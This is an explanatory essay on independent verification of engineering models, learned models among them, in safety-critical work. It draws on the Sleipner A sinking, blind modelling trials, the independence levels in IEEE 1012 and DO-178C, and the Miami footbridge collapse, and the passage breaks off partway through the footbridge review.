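# Assurance and Independent Verification of Complex Models in Safety-Critical Engineering

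## Computer models in safety decisions, and the case for checking them independently

In engineering, independent verification means having someone other than the designer check the calculations that the safety of a structure or machine depends on. For example, a second engineer might recalculate the loads on a bridge, or an outside firm might review the stress calculations for a pressure vessel before anyone fills it. The checker can usually follow such work line by line. Engineers now also rely on computer models that nobody can follow in that way, including some produced by machine learning. How far independent checking can extend to these models is still an open question.

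The question matters most for safety-critical systems, which the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines as systems whose failure or malfunction can harm their users, the public or the environment. Examples include reactors, aircraft, train brakes, gas pipeline controls and hospital ventilators. Harm covers injury and damage to health, property or the environment, and a system's safety risk depends on how often it causes harm and how severe the harm is. No system has zero risk, so engineers try to reduce the risk below a level that society will tolerate. In some industries they have made it very low. At the 2022 accident rate for commercial jets, a person who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

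Three kinds of model inform decisions about such systems. One is the physics simulation, which starts from known laws. In finite element analysis, a standard method in structural engineering, a program divides a shape such as a concrete wall into many small pieces and solves the equation Ku = f. The term f lists the forces at the points where the pieces join, K describes how stiffly the pieces resist, and u is the unknown movement of each point. The movements give the stresses, which a designer uses to decide how thick to make the wall.

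A statistical model starts from measurements and a formula with a few adjustable numbers. A laboratory might flex thirty welded samples until they break. An engineer then fits a line relating load to the number of cycles each sample survived, and uses it to estimate how long a similar weld should last.

A learned model also comes from data, but nobody writes out the rule it follows. It is usually a neural network, a program containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers. To build a network that finds pedestrians, developers collect street photographs in which people have marked the pedestrians, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers step by step to reduce the network's errors on those photographs. The network can then mark pedestrians in new photographs, usually correctly. The border between statistical and learned models is blurred because both are fitted to data. In practice,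 an engineer can read the two coefficients of a fitted line, but a large network has too many numbers to read.

### How a wrong output becomes harm

A wrong number does damage only when a person or machine acts on it. The most familiar case is a design decision. In 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian offshore platform, sank while engineers were lowering it in a fjord. The base had 24 round cells, with triangular concrete frames called tricells where they met, and the tricell walls had to hold back the water. The finite element analysis underestimated the shear stress in those walls by 47 percent. *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, in Canadian Consulting Engineer, recounts that because of this error, the wall that failed had no stirrups, the steel loops that reinforce concrete against shear. It gave way at a depth of 65 metres. When engineers repeated the analysis more carefully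 after the accident, it predicted failure at 62 metres, so the method could have given the right answer.

Ivar (1997), of the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, attributed the platform's sinking to two simultaneous errors, the inaccurate analysis and a poor choice in the detailing of the steel. Tests support this explanation, indicating that the tricell could have withstood roughly another 20 metres of water if certain steel bars had been about half a metre longer, even without more stirrups.

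An inspection decision can go wrong even when the instruments work. On 25 July 2010, a 30-inch Enbridge oil pipeline ruptured in a wetland at Marshall, Michigan. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012). Instruments had detected cracks in the pipe in 2005. According to an investigator quoted by the Center for Public Integrity, Enbridge did not understand what the cracks meant, and did not combine the crack data with separate measurements of wall thickness in a way that would have led it to dig up the pipe. The cracks kept growing until they joined.

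A later accident on an Enbridge gas pipeline killed one person and injured six. The safety issues that the NTSB (2022) identified included limits in the analysis of data from inspection tools that travel inside the pipe. They also included insufficiently cautious assumptions in the model used to calculate the potential impact radius, the distance within which a rupture could endanger people.

When a model is built into a product, its output can go straight to a machine without an engineer reviewing it. If the network in a self-driving car fails to detect a pedestrian, the braking software won't brake for that person. Some errors of this kind are certain to occur. The National Academies committee notes that an error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition. Cars also constantly encounter inputs unlike those in the network's training data, on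 which the committee says a learned model cannot be trusted.

### Checking, and the cost of being wrong

Engineers guard against such errors through verification, validation and assurance. Verification checks that a model or system meets its specification, or solves its equations correctly. Validation checks that a model represents reality well enough for its intended use. For whole systems, *A Unified Framework for Structured Flow Modeling* (2026) gives the usual mnemonic that verification checks whether the engineers built the system right, and validation checks whether they built the right system. Assurance is broader and includes the evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system is safe enough, as well as the work of producing them. Engineers often assemble this material into an assurance case, which the consultancy NCC Group (2026) says should be convincing and understandable.

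How much checking a model needs depends on how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be. Di Francesco (2025), in *Risk management in the era of data-centric engineering*, defines model risk as the expected consequences of an incorrect or otherwise unhelpful output, where "expected" has its mathematical sense. Many engineering standards define risk as probability times consequence, so if a model can go wrong in several separate ways, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on and consequences c₁, c₂ and so on, the model risk is p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … .

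Banks also use the term "model risk" routinely, with a slightly different meaning. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines it as the potential for financial damage from decisions based on a model's output, and warns that even an accurate model can carry high model risk if someone misuses it. Britain's banking supervisor, the PRA, also includes both errors in a model and inappropriate use of its outputs. Engineers have reason to include misuse too, because a crack detector that works well on one kind of steel can do harm when an operator uses it on another.

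A hypothetical example with invented figures shows how the calculation works. A plant has 10,000 welds in its pipework. Inspectors scan around each weld with an ultrasonic probe, which sends high-frequency sound into the steel and records the echoes. A crack changes those echoes. A model trained on earlier recordings processes each scan and marks the ones that may show a crack. A human analyst examines only the marked scans, and every unmarked weld goes back into service.

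Suppose that 100 of the welds contain a crack that needs repair. The model marks 95 of them, along with 300 sound welds. The analyst now has 395 scans to study instead of 10,000. If the analyst judges all of those correctly, five cracked welds remain in service. If each missed crack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a leak before the next inspection, and a leak costs £20 million, the expected cost of the misses is 5 × 0.001 × £20 million, or £100,000. Each false alarm costs £100 of the analyst's time, which adds £30,000. The model risk for one inspection is therefore £130,000.

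That figure means little on its own. Di Francesco argues that an organisation has to weigh model risk against the model's expected benefit, and also consider the risks of its current way of working. If analysts who read all 10,000 scans themselves would miss eight cracks, the expected cost of their misses is £160,000, and the model looks like the safer choice. But this comparison assumes that the model misses only five. If it really misses fifteen, the expected cost is £300,000 and the plant was safer before, even though the model saves the analysts a great deal of time. Someone has to establish the miss rate, and the developer may not be the best person to do it because they want to sell the model.

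Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, tested a commercial system of this sort, called Box, for the US nuclear regulator. They scanned pipe-weld specimens with flaws in known positions, ran the scans through the software and had a senior inspector grade each mark. Box found 92.5 percent of the flaws and missed three. Only 44 percent of the marks that counted in the grading were real flaws, and the rest were false alarms. Because the test included so few flaws, the 95 percent bounds on the detection rate ran from about 81 to 99 percent. Within those bounds, the software could miss anywhere from one to nineteen cracks in the invented plant.

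### Di Francesco's argument

Domenic Di Francesco works on engineering statistics at the Alan Turing Institute in London, and wrote his position paper while on secondment to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. He wants engineers to adopt newer methods of collecting and analysing data, on three conditions. Analysts should tie each calculation to the decision it supports, the profession should keep its standards and skills up to date, and someone should verify the models. He grants that some of the scepticism about new methods in established engineering fields is valid, and offers verification as the way to meet it. Set out in steps, his case for that last condition runs as follows:

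1. Many engineering industries have long had design documents and calculations independently verified.
2. The safety of engineered assets now depends on increasingly complex models.
3. These models resemble complex calculations that engineers already check and use safely.
4. Therefore the same practice of independent verification should apply to them.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on software written by AI agents, describes independent verification and validation as a mature discipline with its own standards. One of them, IEEE 1012, distinguishes three ways a checker can be independent of the developer: technically, managerially and financially. Another, the aviation software standard DO-178C, sets the required checks and how independent they must be according to the level assigned to the software.

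Di Francesco illustrates the growing dependence on complex models with two examples: digital twins, which are computer models of particular physical assets, and surrogate models, which are trained to approximate slower physics simulations. Once trained, some surrogates solve the same equations orders of magnitude faster than conventional methods, so engineers have an obvious reason to use them.

Events since he wrote have strengthened this premise. In 2025, two reactors at the Ringhals plant in Sweden used a machine-learning model to screen ultrasonic scans of the openings in the reactor lid before human analysts looked at them. *From Hours to Minutes* (2025), in the journal of EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, calls this the first AI application in a nuclear plant to need regulatory approval. Screening is attractive because the scans for one lid amount to about four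 miles of data, nearly all of it showing nothing wrong. In earlier field trials, the model passed only about 3 percent of the data to the analysts. Regulators are preparing for more such uses. The HSE plans new guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety law applies to AI, and Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) covers Britain's civil nuclear industry.

Di Francesco calls a model a black box when its internal operations are too complex, or too well hidden, for people to interpret. He argues that large finite element models fit this description as well as neural networks do. Engineers still use finite element analysis routinely, relying on quality assurance, verification and knowledge of the subject, and he thinks a similar approach can work for newer methods such as neural networks. He cites a precedent from Lloyd's Register, a classification society that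 certifies ships and their equipment. It completed what he describes as the first independent verification of a digital twin in the maritime industry, and the evidence was enough to win regulatory approval.

Di Francesco finds the early guidance on digital twins encouraging, but says it consists mainly of high-level recommendations, with little on how to measure a model's reliability where safety depends on it. He proposes that engineers develop, and eventually standardise, methods for checking learned models.

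He adds that assurance has to keep pace with the development of models, so that engineers can tell which uses are adequately safe. Models can change quickly. Elen and colleagues received one version of Box in April 2025 and another in June, and the newer version found every flaw but raised more false alarms. He also suggests that regulators could at first direct complex models, and the work of checking them, towards uses where a failure would do less harm. Engineers could learn from these uses with less risk of harm, and resistance in the profession might soften, though he concedes that these uses may not offer the largest gains in safety or money.

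## Verification, validation and credibility

Di Francesco treats finite element analysis as a complex method that engineers have learned to use safely. Much of the vocabulary for checking such models comes from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which writes standards for computational modelling. ASME's *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* describes verification as checking a computational model against its mathematical description, and validation as checking it against the real application. It also describes uncertainty quantification, which shows how variations in the numerical and physical parameters affect the results. ASME's *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2022) makes the terms consistent across the society's separate standards.

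Verification covers two different jobs, so in practice there are four activities:

- **Checking the code.** An engineer runs the program on a problem with a known exact answer, such as a simple beam under an even load. A wrong result points to a bug, or to a type of element that doesn't suit the problem.
- **Estimating numerical error.** Even a program without bugs gives approximate answers, because it replaces a continuous shape with a mesh of small pieces. The engineer estimates how far one particular result lies from the exact solution of the equations.
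- **Comparing with experiment.** This is validation. The equations themselves may describe the material or the loads badly, and only measurements can reveal that.
- **Quantifying uncertainty.** Engineers know most inputs only roughly. When a bar stretches under a fixed load, its strain (the change in length divided by the original length) is the stress divided by the stiffness. If the stiffness could be 20 percent higher or lower than assumed, the strain could be anywhere from 17 percent lower to 25 percent higher.

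If an engineer compares a model with experiment before estimating its numerical error, the error from a coarse mesh may cancel a mistake in the physics and make the model look better than it is.

### Numerical error in a simple wall

A simplified wall in *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a teaching problem from the international engineering simulation association NAFEMS, shows how large numerical error can be. Seen from above, the wall is a beam 5 metres long, held at both ends, with water pressing evenly on one side. For a strip of wall 1 metre high under a pressure of 1 newton per square metre, the total load is 5 newtons and, by symmetry, each end carries 2.5 newtons. This is the shear force at the end, which tends to slice the wall off its support. It falls linearly to zero at the middle of the wall.

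A simple four-cornered element gives a single value for shear, which is correct at the element's centre if the element is rectangular. An engineer might use the value from the element next to the support as the shear at the support. If that element covers half the wall, its centre is 1.25 metres from the support, and the shear at the centre is only 1.25 newtons. Smaller elements improve the answer because the centre of the nearest one is closer to the support.

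| Elements along half the wall | Shear reported (newtons) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.875 | 25% |
| 4 | 2.1875 | 12.5% |
| 8 | 2.34375 | 6.25% |

On a real project the engineer wouldn't know that the right answer is 2.5, but the first three rows are enough to estimate it. Going from one element to two adds 0.625, and going from two to four adds 0.3125. Each change is half the one before, so all the later changes together should add another 0.3125, which gives 2.5. More generally, if f₁ is the result on one mesh, f₂ is the result after halving the elements, and each halving divides the change by 2ᵖ, then the estimate of the exact answer is f₂ + (f₂ − f₁)/(2ᵖ − 1). Here p is 1. Engineers call this method Richardson extrapolation.

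Estimating a model's numerical error by refining its mesh works only once the changes between successive results shrink steadily. In one NAFEMS bending calculation, going from two elements per edge to four increased the error, and only further refinement reduced it. At a perfectly sharp inner corner, the theoretical stress is infinite, so the computed stress there does not converge, however fine the mesh.

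### Sleipner A

The tricell walls of Sleipner A were of this kind. The design analysis underestimated their shear by 47 percent according to the usual figure, about 45 percent according to NAFEMS, and 43 percent according to Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, a study based on internal reports and interviews with the engineers. The mesh was coarse and its elements were skewed. When NAFEMS built a similar mesh of distorted elements, the shear was wrong by about 48 percent even at the centre of the element. That value was wrong by about 62 percent when used to estimate the shear at the end of the wall.

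Wackers traces how the mesh came to be like this. The design team had thinned the walls to save weight, then found that they were too long for their thickness. To shorten them, the team filled in the sharp corners of the tricells with a little concrete. In the computer model, they added a triangular element in each corner and reduced the number of elements along the wall from six to four, which they thought would not affect accuracy. Veritec, the outside firm that reviewed the design, was concerned about irregular elements. The team reviewed them, proposed corrections elsewhere in the structure and kept the ones in the tricells. The corners of these elements were 13 and 26 degrees away from a right angle, and according to the team's handbook, results were generally good for deviations of up to 45 degrees.

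Wackers concludes that the engineers made no error by the standards they were working to, because no rule prohibited skewed elements. He seems to be right about the rules. But engineers can do a mesh-refinement study without a rule about which elements are acceptable, because the study tests the answer directly. The team couldn't easily have refined the mesh of the whole platform with the computers it had. According to NAFEMS, the normal practice in that situation is to make a separate, finer model of the region of interest.

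Two other checks would have taken less work. One is the hand calculation above, in which each end of the wall carries half the load. The other is to add up the forces at the corners of the elements instead of using the stresses inside them. Those forces balance the applied load, so in NAFEMS's analysis they gave the exact shear on every mesh, including the coarsest. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) therefore recommends more robust ways of calculating such forces and more teaching of basic structural mechanics.

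Estimating numerical error would therefore have caught the shear problem. Checking the code might well have missed it, because a program can pass its benchmarks on rectangular elements and still do badly on skewed ones. Quantifying uncertainty would have missed it too, because varying the water pressure or the stiffness of the concrete would have repeated the same shortfall in every run. A physical test could have exposed the weakness. The builder, Norwegian Contractors, commissioned full-scale trials of eight test sections, but these took place after the sinking, when they confirmed the causes the engineers had identified, according to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018).

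Catching the shear error might not have saved the platform, because the engineers also overestimated the strength of the wall. Canadian Consulting Engineer reports that the formulas in the Norwegian concrete code predicted failure under 120 metres of water, nearly twice the depth at which the wall failed. The design required 105 metres, a safety factor of 1.5 on the 70 metres expected while the builders fitted the deck, when the base would sit about 20 metres deeper than in service. If the 120-metre figure assumed the correct shear, the wall would have passed even with a perfect mesh. Finding the overestimate of strength required validation, by comparing the code's formulas with tests on concrete walls under heavy compression. The project's formal quality assurance procedures missed both mistakes.

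The later analysis that predicted failure at 62 metres used a different program, from the University of Toronto, where researchers had spent years testing how reinforced concrete behaves once it cracks. The program's first run came within about 3 metres of the real depth, but the analysts already knew that depth. The designers of the replacement platform worked by hand, with methods from the slide-rule era, rather than wait for new computer results. Most of the structure was standing by the time those results arrived.

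### Credible for what?

Engineers cannot validate a model for every purpose, so they first define its context of use, which is the specific question they will use the model to answer and the decision that depends on the answer. Credibility, the subject of ASME's 2018 standard for medical devices, V&V 40, is justified trust in the model's predictions for that context. A coarse model of a whole platform might be credible for estimating how far the shafts sway in a storm but useless for deciding whether a tricell wall needs stirrups.

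Sleipner's designers relied partly on evidence from other contexts. Wackers reports that a consultant who reviewed the skewed elements found similar ones in an earlier platform, Gullfaks C, in the domes on top of its cells, and that reviewers had approved them. Some of the team had also used such elements in steel structures. Neither precedent involved the end of a concrete tricell wall, where the design depended on a sharply varying shear force.

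Extending a model beyond the range of its tests is risky for a similar reason. For example, up to a strain of about 0.001, the stress in ordinary structural steel equals 200,000 megapascals times the strain, so a strain of 0.001 corresponds to 200 megapascals. At a strain of 0.01 the same formula gives 2,000 megapascals, but the steel has already begun to yield and carries only about 250. An engineer could learn nothing about yielding from measurements below 0.001, however many or accurate they were.

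Engineers sometimes have to extrapolate from test conditions to the real case because full-scale tests, such as melting a reactor core, can't be run every time a model needs testing. They then need a separate argument that the same physical processes govern both, and ASME has a standard on scaling methods for nuclear power systems. The argument can be good, but it is additional evidence and doesn't follow from the model's agreement with the test data.

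Suppose a developer tested a crack-detection model on pipes with walls 10 to 20 millimetres thick, and it found 95 percent of the cracks. In a pipe with a 40-millimetre wall, the sound travels further and the echoes are weaker, so the 95 percent may not hold. The consequences of a missed crack also depend on how analysts use the model. If they read every scan and use the model only to choose which to read first, a miss delays the crack's detection. If they never look at the unmarked scans, the pipe goes back into service with the crack in it.

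### Seven laboratories and one bone

The best test of a prediction is a blind one, in which analysts commit to their predictions before they see the measurements. In a round robin, several teams work on the same problem. Kluess and colleagues published a round robin in 2019, which Di Francesco cites as evidence that established methods also deserve critical attention. *Biomechanical Importance of Proximal Human Femur Morphology and Mechanics in Orthopaedic Purposes* (Soodmand, 2020) describes the trial in detail.

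The organisers took the thigh bone of a 58-year-old man, fixed its lower end in resin and glued ten strain gauges to its surface. They pressed down on the top with a force that rose to 2,000 newtons, and repeated the experiment five times. Seven biomechanics laboratories in Germany and Austria received a CT scan of the bone and a protocol describing the set-up. Each built its own finite element model and predicted the strains and the movement of the top of the bone without knowing the results.

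Two gauges gave readings that the organisers couldn't reproduce, so the comparison covers the other eight. The organisers divided the difference between the predicted and measured strain at each gauge by the measured strain, then averaged these deviations for each laboratory. Four laboratories had average deviations below 40 percent, and three had averages above 120 percent. *Subject-Specific Finite Element Analysis of the Human Femur*, which compares its own results with the trial's, gives the full range as 22 to 354 percent. The laboratories nearly always predicted correctly whether the bone would stretch or shorten at a gauge. A prediction in the right direction can't be more than 100 percent too small, so the worst averages must come mostly from predicted strains that were far too large.

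Finer meshes didn't reliably give more accurate predictions. The meshes ranged from 72,153 to 4,336,885 elements, a factor of 60. For the movement of the top of the bone, the four laboratories closest to the measurements included the two with the coarsest meshes but neither of the two with the finest. The laboratories differed in much else besides their meshes, so this comparison can't show that refinement is useless. But refinement only brings a model closer to the exact solution of its own equations, so it can't correct a wrong stiffness in those equations.

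The laboratories made very different assumptions about stiffness. One gave the entire bone a stiffness of 17,000 megapascals. Another calculated it point by point from the brightness of the CT scan, using a formula that gives only 2,875 megapascals where the brightness is half its maximum, so the two models differ there by a factor of about six. Kluess and colleagues thought the spread in results was probably explained by differences in material laws, material data and how these were mapped onto the mesh. That seems plausible, though the trial didn't vary these one at a time. The laboratory that used a single stiffness was among the four that came closest on movement.

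Bone is a difficult test case because its stiffness varies from place to place and from person to person, whereas the stiffness of structural steel hardly varies. A trial on a steel frame would probably produce much closer agreement.

### Nineteen programs and one wind turbine

A larger exercise in 2000 produced results that difficult materials can't explain. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) put a research wind turbine 10 metres in diameter into a NASA wind tunnel and recorded its behaviour in more than 1,700 conditions. It then invited specialists to predict 20 cases without seeing the data. *NREL Unsteady Aerodynamics Experiment in the NASA-Ames Wind Tunnel* (Simms, Schreck and colleagues, 2001) reports that thirty experts from 18 organisations took part, using 19 modelling tools.

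In the simplest conditions, a steady wind of 7 metres per second blew straight at the turbine and the air flowed smoothly over the blades. Predictions of power still ranged from 25 to 175 percent of the measured value, and predictions of the force bending the blades ranged from 85 to 150 percent. At higher wind speeds the blades stall, meaning that the air no longer follows their surface, and predictions of power ranged from 30 to 275 percent.

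The measurements are unlikely to be the problem. NREL and NASA recorded air pressure with separate systems, which agreed on average to within 0.22 percent of full scale. The measured values also often lay near the average of the predictions, which made it hard for the modellers to blame the experiment.

Simms and colleagues found that some predicted totals were about right only because the modeller had predicted too much force on one part of a blade and too little on another. A designer who validated such a model only against total power would think it was accurate and would then strengthen the wrong part of the blade. This is another reason to state the context of use before choosing what to measure.

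One program did consistently well in the cases it could handle. It solved the equations of air flow in three dimensions, with fewer simplifications than the faster tools. But it could simulate only the simplest arrangement, with the wind head-on, and a single case took days of computer time. Its user also told NREL that he had gotten poor results with some other blade shapes.

### The method or the analyst?

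A defender of these methods could say that the trials tested the analysts rather than the methods. The finite element method doesn't specify a bone's stiffness, so the laboratories in the femur trial had to choose it. NREL's modellers all received the same description of the turbine, but it included several sets of wind-tunnel data on the blade's cross-section, and they had to decide which to use and how to adapt it to a rotating blade. The participants suspected that these choices explained much of the disagreement in the easy cases.

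The results don't show that the equations are wrong, or that the programs solve them badly. To separate the analyst's effect from the method's, organisers would have to give everyone identical inputs, or have several people run the same program. NREL (2000) planned to follow the blind phase with a calibrated one. *An examination of key aerodynamic modeling issues*, by Coton, Wang and Galbraith, describes how one participating team later examined how sensitive its own program's predictions were to the blade data and other inputs. Three of the organisations in the blind phase had used the same aerodynamics module, AeroDyn. Comparing their results could have given a rough idea of how much the analyst matters, but NREL had promised the participants anonymity and published the predictions without names.

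But the objection fails as a defence of the predictions, because the result a designer receives depends on both the program and the analyst. NREL deliberately included both for this reason. If a method leaves so many choices open that specialists with the same information disagree by a factor of seven, relying on one specialist's answer is risky, whoever is to blame. A trained neural network removes part of this variation, since two people who give it the same scan will normally get the same marks, but its developers also made choices when they collected the data and trained it.

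The blind predictions for one bone and one turbine show that experts using an established method can still be badly wrong, though two cases can't establish how accurate engineering models are in general. Wind turbines could work anyway because, as Simms and colleagues explain, designers used safety factors to cover loads they couldn't predict, and accepted heavier components as a result. The designers of Sleipner A couldn't add as much margin, because a concrete platform with walls that are too thick won't float. They therefore used low safety factors and depended more heavily on the calculation.

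This complicates the precedent that Di Francesco draws from finite element analysis. Engineers use finite element models safely, but much of the safety comes from margins, physical tests and hand calculations that would catch or absorb a bad prediction. Anyone who cites that precedent to justify using a learned model needs to show what will catch or absorb the learned model's bad predictions.

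## Independence of the checker

A second engineer can catch a bad prediction if they are free to look for it. An outside reviewer of Sleipner A was worried about irregular elements, but the design team still kept the ones in the tricells. The value of a check depends on who does it, who decides what they examine and who pays them.

An annex to the 2004 edition of the software standard IEEE 1012 defines three kinds of independence (Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers [IEEE], 2005). Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in developing the software, and work out for themselves what problem it has to solve and how it solves it. They also use their own analysis tools where they can. If a separate version of a large simulation would cost too much, they may share the developer's, but they must first test it for errors that could hide errors in the software.

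Managerial independence means that a separate organisation is responsible for the checking. The checkers choose which parts to examine, which methods to use and when to do the work. They report to the client's managers and the developers at the same time, without needing the developers' approval first. Financial independence means that an organisation other than the developer controls the budget, so the developer can't cut the check short by diverting the money for it. In its *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, Malaysia's digital agency, JDN, requires technical, managerial and financial independence, and wants them to hold in perception as well as in reality.

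In peer review within a team, a colleague who checks the calculations may well find a mistake, but usually shares the designer's manager, budget and software, and may have helped choose the assumptions. IEEE 1012 describes five common forms of independence, of which the embedded form is the closest to this kind of review.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
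| Classical | A separate organisation | Full | Full | Full |
| Modified | Separate staff who report to the main contractor | Full | Partial | Full |
| Integrated | A separate organisation working alongside the developers | Partial | Full | Full |
| Internal | Other staff of the developer | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Embedded | Other staff of the developer, working alongside the team | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

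The arrangements lower in the table also have advantages. Internal checkers already know the system, and embedded ones give quick feedback. But according to IEEE, regulations generally require the classical arrangement when an error could kill people.

In the hypothetical plant, an outside laboratory would be technically independent if it tested the crack-detection model on its own welds with its own staff. It would lack managerial independence if the developer decided which welds count and set the deadline. It would also lack financial independence if the developer paid for the tests and could hire a different laboratory next time.

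In the invented figures, missed cracks cost the plant £160,000 per inspection with analysts alone, £100,000 with a model that misses five cracks and £300,000 with one that misses fifteen. Suppose the plant's engineers think the model has a one in four chance of missing fifteen and otherwise misses five. If they use it untested, the average cost is 0.75 × £100,000 + 0.25 × £300,000 = £150,000, which is £10,000 less than with analysts alone.

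Suppose a laboratory can tell the plant for certain which kind of model it has. The plant would go back to the analysts if the model was bad, so the average cost would fall to 0.75 × £100,000 + 0.25 × £160,000, or £115,000. The test is therefore worth up to £35,000 per inspection. But it is worth nothing to the plant if the laboratory passes every model because it wants the developer's next contract.

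### How professions decide who must check

Full independence is expensive, so most professions demand it only for some of their work. British highway engineers have had a formal scheme for checking designs since the 1970s, when the government responded to a series of bridge failures around the world. Designing Buildings' *Design and Check Certificates* describes four categories, from category 0 for simple structures such as roadside masts to category 3 for the most complex. In the lower categories, the checker can be another engineer from the designer's own team. Category 2 requires a separate team, which may belong to the same firm, and category 3 requires a separate firm.

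The current rules, in Highways England's *Technical approval of highway structures* (2021), also require the designer to agree the design criteria with the checker before submitting them for approval. This makes the two sets of results comparable, but it also means that both the designer and the checker will probably miss a mistake in the agreed criteria.

In aviation, DO-178C grades software by the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. The grade determines how many objectives the developer must meet and how many of these someone else must verify.

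| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that require independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

DO-178C defines independence more narrowly than IEEE 1012. For verification, it requires only that the person who checks an item is not the person who developed it, and both can work for the same company. Level A software can therefore satisfy the standard with checkers who lack financial independence, though aviation authorities also oversee the process from outside. A software tool can also take the checker's place, but the developer may have to qualify the tool unless someone checks its outputs.

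NASA has separate organisations check its most important software. *SWE-141* requires this for human spaceflight, projects that cost more than $1 billion over their lifetime or carry significant radioactive material, and some cheaper projects whose payloads belong to the two classes with the lowest tolerance for risk. The checkers normally come from NASA's own verification facility, and they can't belong to a company associated with the developer. NASA's *IV&V Overview* explains that a central directorate funds the verification programme, although projects may also pay for services directly. Hunt (2012), in *An approach to Return on Investment (ROI) for Independent Verification and Validation*, traces the programme's founding in 1993 to recommendations from the National Research Council and the commission on the Challenger accident.

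Even NASA's arrangement has gaps. If central funding runs short, a project that qualifies has to pay for the checking itself or obtain a waiver. The checkers also negotiate their plan with the project they will check. And NASA has moved the power to add other projects to the list from its head of safety to the heads of the mission directorates, who have more reason to worry about cost and delay.

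The three schemes measure risk differently. The highway categories depend mainly on complexity, which affects how likely a mistake is. The DO-178C levels depend on how bad the consequences would be. NASA uses cost and importance, as well as danger to people. A scheme that considers only the probability of a mistake, or only its consequences, can misgrade a model. For example, a large neural network in a minor role would rank high for complexity and low for consequence. IEEE 1012 combines probability and consequence in a grid that plots the severity of an error against the likelihood of the conditions that trigger it.

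Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, manufacturers can assess many machines themselves. But they must involve a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state, for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that perform safety functions. An example might be a camera system that learns to recognise people and stops a robot arm when someone comes near. The same rule applies to a learned safety system built into a machine, though the notified body then has to examine only that system.

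The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. It doesn't define "self-evolving", so it could be disputed whether the term covers a network that stops learning before it goes on sale. The hypothetical crack detector would probably fall outside the rule in any case, since it advises analysts and doesn't perform a safety function in a machine. Manufacturers choose and pay their notified body, so it isn't fully independent of them financially. The regulation partly protects against this by forbidding the body to base its managers' and assessors' pay on the number of assessments they carry out or on the results.

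### The Miami footbridge

On 15 March 2018, a concrete footbridge under construction for Florida International University fell onto a road in Miami. Six people died, five of them in vehicles under the bridge, and ten were injured. FIGG designed the bridge, MCM built it, and the Florida Department of Transportation (FDOT) supervised the project. The NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019) gives errors in FIGG's calculations for one joint as the probable cause and an inadequate independent review as a contributing cause.

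The bridge had a deck and a canopy, with a single line of concrete struts between them. At the north end, a strut called member 11 met the deck at an angle of about 32 degrees. Because of this slope, the force in the strut pushed sideways along the deck about 1.6 times as hard as it pressed down. The builders had cast the strut on top of concrete that had already hardened, so the joint relied on friction and on steel bars that crossed the surface. FIGG ignored any bonding between the two layers of concrete, which reduces the American code's formula for the joint's resistance to

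V = μ(Af + P)

Here μ is a friction factor, which FIGG took as 1.0. A is the area of steel crossing the surface, f is the stress at which the steel yields, and P is the force pressing the surfaces together. The designer multiplies V by 0.9 as a margin, and the result must exceed the sideways force.

FIGG made mistakes on both sides of this comparison. To calculate P, it increased the bridge's weight by 25 percent. Designers normally do this to be cautious about loads, but here the extra weight made the joint seem to grip better. Partly for this reason, FIGG calculated a joint capacity about 20 percent higher than the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) did after the collapse.

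The error in the sideways force was larger. FIGG had four computer models of the bridge, one of which represented the main span while a transporter moved it into place. A two-dimensional model of the finished structure gave a force of about 2,000 kips at the joint (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force). Two three-dimensional models of the main span gave less than 1,000 kips. FIGG used these two models to design all the joints in the span, and the NTSB couldn't determine why it had ignored the higher figure.

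After the collapse, four FHWA staff members each modelled the span as it stood when it fell, using four different software packages. Their results for the joint were 1,806, 1,816, 1,835 and 1,846 kips, a range of about 2 percent. That is far narrower than in the blind trials on the bone and the wind turbine, but these modellers already knew which joint had failed. Their results at the top of member 11 varied more, from 1,254 to 1,504 kips. FIGG's figure there was about 91 percent too low. One of the FHWA models was three-dimensional, like FIGG's, so the use of a three-dimensional model doesn't explain FIGG's error.

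By a rough hand calculation, the joint's resistance was about 30 percent less than the sideways force on it. If the sideways force was 1,820 kips, the downward force was about 1,820 ÷ 1.6, or 1,140 kips. FIGG's design had 4.8 square inches of steel across the joint, which at 60 kips per square inch adds 288 kips. Multiplying the total by 0.9 gives a resistance of about 1,285 kips. The NTSB estimated that the joint needed another 13 square inches of steel.

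Equipment World's *Engineer of collapsed Miami bridge removed from Texas bridge project* reports that FIGG denied fault and blamed flaws in construction. The builders did leave the hardened concrete smoother than FIGG's calculations assumed. But FIGG's drawings didn't specify roughening it at that joint, and the NTSB concluded that the joint would have been too weak even with a rough surface.

### The review that missed it

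The verification required by Florida's rules should have caught the error. Because the design was unusual, FDOT's manual required a separate firm to verify it with different programs and processes; checking the designer's own calculations was not enough. FIGG originally planned to have another of its own offices verify the design, which IEEE would class as an internal arrangement. In June 2016, FDOT told FIGG that it needed an outside firm.

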